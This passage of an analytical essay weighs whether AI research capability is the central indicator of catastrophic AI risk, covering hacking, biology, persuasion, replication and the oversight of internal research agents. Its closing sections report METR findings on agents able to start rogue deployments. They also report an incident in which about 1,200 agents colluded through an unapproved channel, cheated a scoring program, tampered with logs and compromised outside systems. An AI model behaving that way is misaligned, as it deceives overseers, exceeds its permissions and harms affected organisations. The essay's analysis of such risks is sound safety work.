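This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed capability level, which cost less to run each year. It works less well if the informative experiments are nearly as big as the largest training runs. In that case, better algorithms make each big run produce a more capable model, but the company still can't afford more of these runs.

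A related worry is that new algorithms may need large machines to be any use. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others, which finds that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *T* is the computing power used for training:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000, and it stays at 10,000 if automated researchers raise *A* to 1,000 without changing *T*. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they kept buying larger machines. Researchers with a fixed supply of machines might look for different algorithms.

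The dispute also changes how much work AI must already be doing. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the starting point is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, without faster growth in training computing. If software supplied half of the old progress, it must now run three times as fast:

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2

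If software supplied two-thirds, a speedup of 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times and assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally. Labour must then have grown by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company has to keep adding labour to maintain the new pace.

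Her figure is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though METR gave those polls very little weight. The earlier rough formula for converting labour into pace turned that gain into a pace of 4.3, not 2. The two calculations differ mainly in how severely they assume computing power limits research, and that assumption changes the result by more than a factor of two.

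The Indian Express quotes METR saying it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" to further progress at Anthropic. thezvi takes this to mean that there is no clear obstacle to full automation, perhaps within a year. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so METR could not observe what would happen if that growth stopped.

Computing power can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already running inside AI companies. It could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone would fade. But it is slower than the software loop, and people can block it. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

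Better data could narrow the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. The 2026 paper proposes that companies give randomly chosen teams extra labour or extra machines. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the machines, or both.

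### The 15 per cent test

The growth model treats research as fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test that also works while people do part of the research. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them say they wrote the paper to help forecast capabilities.

They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training computing. Such an acceleration happens when the product of three quantities is above 1:

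(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the ratio estimated above, about 1. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the last quantity and get about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Nobody has properly measured the middle quantity. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, a one-point rise in the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. In other words, whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, the resulting AI must double the company's research effort.

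To see how close this is, the authors compare two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by about half, which isn't enough. The authors conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

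The calculation is very rough, as they acknowledge. The survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort should rise by less than engineers' productivity because labour is only one input. All of this suggests that the true figure is below 9 per cent. But the threshold is also uncertain. It falls from 15 to about 7 per cent if algorithmic progress is estimated at tenfold rather than threefold, and 9 per cent would then exceed it.

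An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The latest version of the paper is dated 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In the staff polls, the productivity gain from the best internal model was estimated at about twice that from Claude Mythos 5. A doubling is a logarithmic increase of ln(2), or 0.69, so it would meet the 15 per cent test if the newer model were less than about 4.6 points ahead. The gap would have to be even smaller because labour is only one input. Emoji polls are weak evidence, but they show how the answer could change from one model to the next.

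Passing the test once would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips uses half of the hardware's capacity, AI can make that code at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on parts that AI is worse at improving.

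Forecasters gave this sort of acceleration fairly low odds before most of the recent evidence appeared. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 per cent. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR now thinks the pace could by default accelerate further.

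### Hacking needs software, biology needs laboratories

Even if the feedback turns out to be strong, the gains may not reach a domain where AI could do great harm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities lagged for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

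Hacking is on the narrow side of this line. A developer can put a copy of a program on an isolated machine, let a model look for a way in, and check automatically whether it succeeded. The model can practise millions of times inside a data centre, and a research agent could build many of the exercises. Some obstacles remain, such as industrial equipment whose software the model has never seen, but most of the required practice needs only software.

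The public record fits this. A research note from METR, *Q* (2026), finds that the discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results has accelerated somewhat. Discoveries of better optimisations, such as faster algorithms, have not accelerated dramatically. The note covers only public discoveries, and companies may have found more than they have disclosed.

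That order fits poorly with the bootstrapping argument. Optimisation is closer to AI research than hacking is, but models' hacking ability rose sharply first. They seem to have become better at hacking because they became better at coding, without AI systems first having to do the research to build their successors. Hacking is therefore good evidence that gains in coding spread to a dangerous domain, but it provides little evidence about whether AI research ability can produce a capability that coding doesn't already bring.

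Biology is a better test of that. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. A better training algorithm might have learned as much from fewer structures, but it would still have needed some. If the relevant measurements don't exist, someone has to grow the cells, run the tests and wait for the results.

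A harmless project, such as making an industrial enzyme work at a higher temperature, might need 20 rounds of experiments, each with three weeks in the laboratory and one week of analysis and planning, for a total of 80 weeks. An AI that does the analysis and planning instantly would cut this to 60 weeks. If it also planned so well that only 10 rounds were needed, the project would take 30 weeks. Most of the time saved comes from running fewer experiments, but each remaining round still takes three weeks in the laboratory.

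A defender of the bootstrapping argument could reply that a much more capable AI could find patterns that people have missed in existing data, simulate some experiments, and pay companies with automated laboratories to run others. It could also advise a person who already has a laboratory, and then it wouldn't have to supply the missing input itself. These are reasons to expect that biology won't stay out of reach forever, but none of them follows from being good at AI research. The system would also need money, human partners, or a way past controls on materials.

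The argument depends heavily on what "long" means in the fourth premise. If laboratory experiments impose a delay of two years, defenders get two years to prepare, however many generations of AI appear in that time. But they would face a far more capable AI at the end of it.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who recently joined OpenAI but gives these views as his own, thinks the debate confuses two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

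Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He also points out that, besides training models, AI companies now spend enormously more on running them, including for research. The acceleration may therefore partly reflect how much money the companies can raise.

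In an earlier post on Hyperdimensional, he expected huge AI workforces whose only objective would be to make themselves smarter. He agrees that weak recursion could bring very fast progress over the next year or so and make AI considerably more dangerous in areas such as cryptography and chemical design. But he objects to people who see any use of AI to improve AI as the start of an unstoppable process, and to the bans they propose.

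This is persuasive as a warning against announcing that recursive self-improvement has arrived, but less convincing as a way to sort safe cases from dangerous ones. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether progress keeps speeding up depends on the strength of the feedback, and nothing special happens at the point of full automation. Iron and railways fed back into their own production too weakly to keep speeding up. AI could have much stronger feedback while people still approve every project. Those people would then tend to become the bottleneck, as Ball's question about who specifies the tasks suggests, but AI might already have progressed a long way by then.

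### Salvaggio's objections

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the self-improvement loop itself. Much of the recent improvement in models comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, notably coding and maths. He accepts that this improvement is real, but argues that it doesn't show models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves without limit.

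Salvaggio next objects that a company's agents tend to converge on the same ideas, because they are many copies of the same trained model. He compares them to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound loops until it becomes a howl. He cites the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did not change course when an approach was plainly failing.

Finally, he asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Something has to signal that one version is better than another, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. If people do both, the system that improves itself includes them.

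The comparison with a microphone leaves out experiments. Whether a training run lowers the error doesn't depend on what the agents expected, so the result brings new information into the loop. Developers can also make the agents more varied by mixing models or rewarding unusual proposals, and Salvaggio says that supplying variety is possible. But an experiment corrects the agents only if the measurement is sound and they act on it, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short on both.

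Cunningham and colleagues largely agree with him about checkable tasks, since they also expect narrow gains to come first. They add that narrow progress could become broad if a system optimising only for benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm would help in fields where data are scarce, including biology. This is only a possibility, but it is the most direct route from a good optimiser to the wide range of abilities that Bostrom had in mind.

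The question about the self is the easiest to answer, because the AI research set can belong to a group of systems, so no single "self" has to improve. Salvaggio's question is still a useful check on any claim of full automation, because anyone who answers it must say who or what judges the results.

### What a moderate version can drop

Many people's concerns about automated AI research don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which Tom Davidson presents as a rough research note, sets the danger threshold at AI that makes a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Davidson says very fast progress without additional computing power may well never happen.

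Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality used to halve every year. At three times the pace, it would halve every four months, an eightfold gain in efficiency in a year. Davidson compares this with going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more computing power, but starting from an already very capable system. He expects this pace would require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks.

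The harm comes partly from speed. Companies can roughly see how many chips their rivals have, which today reassures them that nobody is secretly racing ahead. Fast software progress would remove that reassurance and push them all to hurry. A company that controlled an AI workforce with the output of millions of experts could also gain enormous power before regulators understood what was happening. A misaligned AI could tamper with the models it helped to build.

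This version of the argument doesn't require AI to work without human experts, because a company can triple its pace while people still direct the research. It also doesn't require the feedback to sustain itself. A spurt that fades after a few doublings could be enough, and the growth model allows one even when *λ* is smaller than *β*.

The argument still needs the other two premises, since faster research that never reached a dangerous domain would not cause a catastrophe. But they need to hold in only one such domain, and hacking is the obvious candidate. This supports the more modest conclusion that AI research capability would lead to *some* catastrophic capability fairly soon, with biology and anything else that depends on slow physical work following after an uncertain delay.

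A company could also reach the moderate version's threshold without anyone noticing an explosion. Davidson's early warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in eighteen months, plausibly because of AI. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's software progress is two to three times its old pace, the company may be near or past that sign, although her baseline is more recent than Davidson's and the underlying benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks. Davidson advises a company in that position to pause development until it has strong protections, including security good enough to stop a government from stealing its models.

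## Which catastrophic risks arise without it

The bootstrapping argument supports only the sufficiency half of centrality. The other half, necessity, is the claim that there is little catastrophic risk until AI systems have the whole AI research set, and it needs a separate test. No known system has the whole set, so if a current model could already help cause a catastrophe, the necessity claim would be false.

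Only one of Karnofsky's six tripwires concerns AI research, so the other five are a good place to look for catastrophic risks that arise without it. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: AI that could guide a non-expert through making a basic one, and AI that could raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of a team of top experts. Two concern hacking: AI that could put a moderately resourced state on a par with the best intelligence services, and AI that could greatly speed up the discovery or use of serious software flaws. The fifth is AI that makes professional persuasion much more effective per dollar.

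Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another tripwire would give early warning of them. He uses AI research as a proxy for automated research in fields such as robotics and surveillance, but not for the other five tripwires.

How dangerous a capability is also depends on who uses it. CSIS explains this with two terms, gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Most actors already have some of these resources, and AI can supply some of what they lack.

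An AI model makes the biggest difference to actors who lack mainly what AI can supply. If a model explained uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, for example, that person would still have no uranium or centrifuges. The same explanation could help a state much more if it already had scientists and a civilian nuclear industry, but it would do little for a state that already had nuclear weapons.

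### Hacking

A damaging cyber attack requires several abilities that AI research also requires, including reading large codebases, working out why a program misbehaves and carrying out a long series of steps without losing track of the goal. It also requires knowledge of how security fails, a way into the target, and someone or something inclined to attack, but not judgment about which AI experiments are worth running. Attackers tend to find out quickly whether a step has worked, so persistence can make up for poor judgment more easily than in AI research.

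The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack without help. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

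Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10.

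These simulations were easier than many real targets. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside. One such attack would not be a catastrophe, but one could occur if someone ran many copies of the model against many networks, or if a better model attacked the systems everyone relies on.

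OpenAI thinks it has built a model of the second kind. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

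The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used web browser, based on previously unknown flaws. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained unauthorised privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

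The outside evidence is a little weaker. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened.

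The label still matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical capability as one that creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and one that disrupts critical infrastructure. Yet OpenAI also judged that Astra falls short of even the lower of its two thresholds for AI self-improvement. So by OpenAI's own assessment, a model far from having the AI research set could contribute to a catastrophe if nobody restrained it.

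This is the best evidence against the necessity claim, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI considers Astra safe enough to release with its safeguards, and no catastrophe has happened. In 2024, Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for hacking than for some of his other tripwires. Major attacks had cost tens of billions of dollars in some years, but the trend seemed to be downward. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and AI can also help them investigate attacks faster. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

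### Biological weapons

Laboratory biology and AI research both require people to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, work out why, and distrust a result that looks too good. Biology also requires materials, equipment, manual skill and time.

Models already give very good written advice. In OpenAI's test of 322 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, Astra got 56 per cent completely right. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent, according to the system card. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with those who had only the internet.

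Following a protocol is harder. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, that was four people with AI help and five without.

The numbers are too small to rule out a considerable benefit. The trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6 to at least about 22 per cent, so it would probably have missed a doubling. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Still, more than nine in ten people failed with or without AI, so they evidently needed much more than good advice.

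OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. Astra passed the warning mark on three of OpenAI's four tests for this level. On one of the three, it passed the 80 per cent mark only because OpenAI, as a precaution, counted refusals to answer as correct, which raised the score from 63 to 90 per cent. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

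A model reaches the Critical level if it can help experts develop a dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a threat with no human help. Astra passed none of OpenAI's four current tests for this level. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly judged that its models had reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for novel weapons. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. This fits the ladder account, since a group with a laboratory and trained staff can use advice that a novice can't.

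A biological attack could do enormous damage. Karnofsky points out that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, and an engineered pathogen could be worse than a natural one. This threat model doesn't require AI that can do AI research. But there is no public evidence that a general-purpose model has brought a novice close to a working weapon, so biology is a less clear counterexample to the necessity claim than hacking.

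### Persuasion

Persuasion has the least in common with AI research. It requires a good understanding of people, relevant facts and an audience, but almost no engineering. A model could become extremely persuasive without being able to fix a training program.

Current models are very good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

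Karnofsky's tripwire concerns the effect per dollar, which could rise much more than the effect per conversation. Suppose a conversation with a canvasser costs $20 and one with an AI costs 20 cents. If the AI is three times as effective in each conversation, it achieves 300 times as much for the same money. But a campaign also has to find people willing to talk to its AI, whereas the participants in an experiment have already agreed to take part. CSIS similarly points out that AI can produce huge quantities of propaganda without giving its author an audience.

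It is also unclear how persuasion would cause a catastrophe of this size. Karnofsky mentions manipulated elections, rich people buying more political power, and a rogue AI persuading a developer's employees to switch off its safeguards, but he concedes that the damage is hard to quantify. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it thought the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole.

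Those are reasonable grounds for leaving persuasion out of a framework about sudden, severe harm, but they don't show that the risk is small. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that a potentially dangerous capability can pass the expert level before the AI research set is complete, though not that this capability is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, obtains money and computing power, and resists attempts to shut it down. This requires software engineering and the ability to run jobs on many machines, as AI research does. The system also needs the security skills to avoid detection, a source of income, and perhaps people who will help it. It can survive without research judgment, because a copy can keep running even if it never improves.

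Researchers disagree about whether such a system would be dangerous. Sceptics point out that the copies would have far less computing power than the leading companies and, unless they were extremely good at AI research, would fall further behind with every new generation of models. Running more copies would also make them easier to find. The more plausible routes to catastrophe involve expert hacking, which is much harder than paying for a server.

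People who take the threat more seriously mostly argue that copies could undermine an attempt to slow AI development, not that mediocre copies would multiply until they caused a disaster. They think many independent groups of copies could be hard to eliminate, as hacker networks are, and might go on improving while the companies obeyed the slowdown. Sceptics reply that a world able to enforce a slowdown could also cut off most of the copies' computing power. That would help, but companies are much easier to police than software running in unknown places, because they have offices and employees.

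Replication can also serve as a proxy for other dangers. If a model can't keep itself running on the internet, it probably can't do great damage as an independent rogue. Ruling out replication therefore rules out a range of other scenarios in which the model has left the company, but not those in which it uses the access its developer has given it.

OpenAI used to cover replication and self-improvement in a single category called Model Autonomy. Its 2025 framework split them and made only self-improvement a tracked category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards, because OpenAI thought self-improvement could cause a rapid, hard-to-track and possibly irreversible acceleration in AI capabilities. OpenAI thought its threat models for replication weren't mature enough, so replication became a research category, which it studies but does not yet tie to thresholds.

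OpenAI's definition also leaves few harms under replication, because it counts only severe harm that the system causes without using capabilities from the tracked categories. If rogue copies shut down a power grid by hacking, that harm would fall under cybersecurity.

This harm fits the necessity claim best of the four. Copies would need most of the AI research set and a great deal of computing power to keep pace with the leading companies. They could survive with much less, but would then have no obvious way to cause a catastrophe unless they were also good at something else.

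### Three replies

Defenders of a single measure can reply that hacking isn't a separate risk, because models get better at it by getting better at coding and at working for long periods without help. The evidence supports this. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The comparable figure for software tasks, based on METR's data, was 4.2 months. At those rates, hacking tasks get about six times longer each year and software tasks about seven times longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend for hacking, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

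But if hacking depends on coding and autonomy, a model can become dangerous as soon as those components are good enough, even if it still lacks research judgment. The reply is a good argument for watching the early components of the AI research set, but it doesn't show that there is little risk until the set is complete.

The reply is also much weaker outside hacking. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as its predecessor, but it made little progress on some of the tests that OpenAI uses as proxies for dangerous biological design. On one test the score went from 0.529 to 0.528, and on another it rose from 0.30 to 0.40. The warning mark for both is 0.6. An analyst who used coding ability to predict biological ability would have expected a much bigger change.

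A different reply is that the largest harms come later. A hacking campaign might cost $100 billion, whereas superintelligent AI that escaped human control could kill everyone. If so, it makes sense to give AI research the most attention. But the necessity claim is that there is *little* risk before then, and that depends on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. A $50 billion cyber attack would be well above Karnofsky's lower cut-off but below the figure Saeri and colleagues give as an example. A pandemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe by any definition in use.

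The reply also assumes that the worst harms are the hardest to cause. In the CSIS account, a gate's height represents only how hard a harm is to cause, not how bad it would be, so some terrible harms might become feasible quite early. Even a moderate annual risk adds up during the wait. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent each year, for example, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6 per cent.

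The most practical reply is that a single measure is easier to watch than separate thresholds, which take a lot of work and still leave room for argument. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports a July dispute about the attack on Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the models might need to demonstrate a more severe class of attack. OpenAI has kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High. It said at first only that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it settled the question several weeks later.

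A threshold for AI research is no easier to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, objects that OpenAI has never said what counts as a "generational improvement" or how many months "several months" means. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Outside organisations also tested Astra's biology and hacking capabilities, but its self-improvement results all come from OpenAI.

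The essay proposes a simpler rule of halting development when models can complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that take people two months, or about 350 working hours. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes 12 hours, and AISI says the newest models do so well on its long tasks that it can calculate their limits only by restricting how much text they may process. Applying the rule to hacking would require building and validating tests nearly thirty times as long, and software tests would need to be just as long. A single number is easier to read, but producing it may take as much work as testing hacking and biology directly.

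### One model seen in two ways

Astra shows what each approach would miss. The table gives OpenAI's assessment under separate thresholds.

| Capability | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Critical | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, with no expert guidance |
| Biology and chemistry | High, but not Critical | Past the warning mark on three of four High tests and none of the four Critical tests |
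| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78 per cent of 41 real debugging tasks from OpenAI's research; improved small training runs |
| Persuasion | No level | OpenAI handles it outside the framework |
| Replication | No level | OpenAI studies it but has set no threshold |

Astra is a real, less extreme version of the imaginary model M. An analyst who looked only at the AI research set would see that Astra is strong at engineering but still well short of full automation. OpenAI says its small training test doesn't show that Astra could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model. If the analyst concluded from this that the risk was low, they would miss the model's most dangerous capability and its possible help to novices in biology.

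The levels aren't on a common scale, so the table doesn't show that Astra is "better" at hacking than at AI research. OpenAI could have set its self-improvement threshold lower and reached a different result. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" a few days after releasing Astra, which is hard to reconcile with reading "below High" as reassuring. But changing the self-improvement threshold would not make Astra worse at hacking.

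Separate thresholds can also miss the added danger of capabilities in combination. OpenAI acknowledges one such case, in which a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone for long periods might get around the company's own monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. Someone has to think of each such combination and add it to the framework. Separate thresholds also miss anything the developer has chosen not to track, such as persuasion.

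Separate thresholds also show which levels a model has reached, but not how soon the next model will reach a higher one. OpenAI released its first model with High hacking ability in February 2026 and named its first Critical one about seven months later, in September. If AI research had been going twice as fast and hacking ability had kept pace, the same progress would have taken about three and a half months. OpenAI is now preparing safeguards for models that reach the Critical level in biology, and has held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists to work out what to test for. OpenAI can't use a measure of AI research to determine whether Astra is dangerous in biology, but the measure could help it estimate how long it has to finish those safeguards.

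## How risk changes from research agents and their successors

The indexing claim should be most likely to hold for research agents inside a developer and the successors they help build, because these systems are the closest to AI research.

### Five stages

Indexing needs a value for *s*, the stage the AI research set has reached. One workable scale has five stages, which differ in how much AI systems do between human decisions.

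| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools for single tasks | Write a function, explain an error, summarise a result | Everything else, and they see each output |
| 2. Agents for defined work | Complete tasks that would take a researcher a few days | Define each task and judge the result |
| 3. Agents that run projects | Plan an investigation, choose its experiments and interpret them | Set priorities and approve major steps |
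| 4. Full automation | All the research, at least as fast as before | Nothing the research needs |
| 5. Research beyond the best people | Find methods that no human researcher would have found | Nothing the research needs, and they may be unable to follow it |

By their own accounts, the leading developers are in stage 2 and starting on stage 3. OpenAI's "automated research intern" does defined tasks lasting a few days, and Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under supervision. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments for days, but they did stage 3 work badly because they couldn't judge what they had found.

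A company can also be at different stages in different parts of its research. It might let agents run whole projects to speed up training code while people make every decision about what to scale up. The most independent work the agents routinely do is the better guide to the risk from the agents themselves, because it determines how long they act without anyone looking.

### Access from the inside

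A research agent that tampered with a frontier model would not first have to break into the company, as an outsider would, because it needs access to the training code to improve it. Sarma and colleagues note that these agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, and they consider this a security problem already.

With this access, an agent needs less capability to cause harm. Unlike a rogue copy on the internet, it already runs on its developer's machines and at the developer's expense. Changing a few lines in the right file might be enough to spoil a safety experiment.

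Agents can have this access months before their model's release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) reported that the American and British government testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) attempts to fill that gap. It sorts the evidence into means (capability), motive (disposition) and opportunity. METR wanted to know whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one part of the work had a tester imagine being an evil version of Claude and look for a way to start such a deployment without getting caught.

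METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it hidden or doing great damage with it, so the finding concerns an early step towards a catastrophe. Akerman, a law firm that summarised the report for business readers, says the agents worked with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict limits on all agents' permissions or require human review of all their work.

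Opportunity tends to grow from stage to stage, because longer projects need wider permissions and leave longer gaps between reviews. In stage 1, a person sees each output before using it. An agent that works alone for three days and acts every 30 seconds takes 8,640 actions before anyone reviews its work. But each company sets its own permissions and review schedule, so two companies at the same stage can give their agents very different opportunities.

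### Why people understand less of the work

Reviews also become less useful as the volume of work grows. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute could read roughly 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, or about one part in 10,000 of the agents' output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power, about 3.3-fold a year, that share falls to around one in a million after four years.

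Nobody needs to read all of it, just as managers don't follow their staff's every thought, because most of those tokens would be reasoning that leads to a short result. But even if only one token in a thousand ended up in code or conclusions that matter, the thousand people could read only a tenth of those, and they would have time for nothing else. Lermen also expects people to become complacent, since those who check a competent system several times and find nothing wrong tend to stop checking.

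Some of this seems to be happening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. The paper's own study of leading open-source AI projects found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code increased. That is a crude measure, because good code needs fewer comments. In a randomised experiment the paper cites, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average.

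The loss matters more at later stages. In stage 1, a person who doesn't understand a piece of code can usually ask the colleague who wrote the code around it, but by stage 3 there may be no such colleague.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents misusing their position inside a developer. OpenAI was testing several models on very hard hacking problems and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on all the problems. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

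OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents compromised parts of the company's research systems and several outside systems. This effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

The case is relevant even though these agents were not doing AI research for OpenAI. They were working inside its research systems, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so safety rules that apply only at release would not have covered it. The agents also showed several components of the AI research set, including coordination and persistence over days, in a project that no person had given them.

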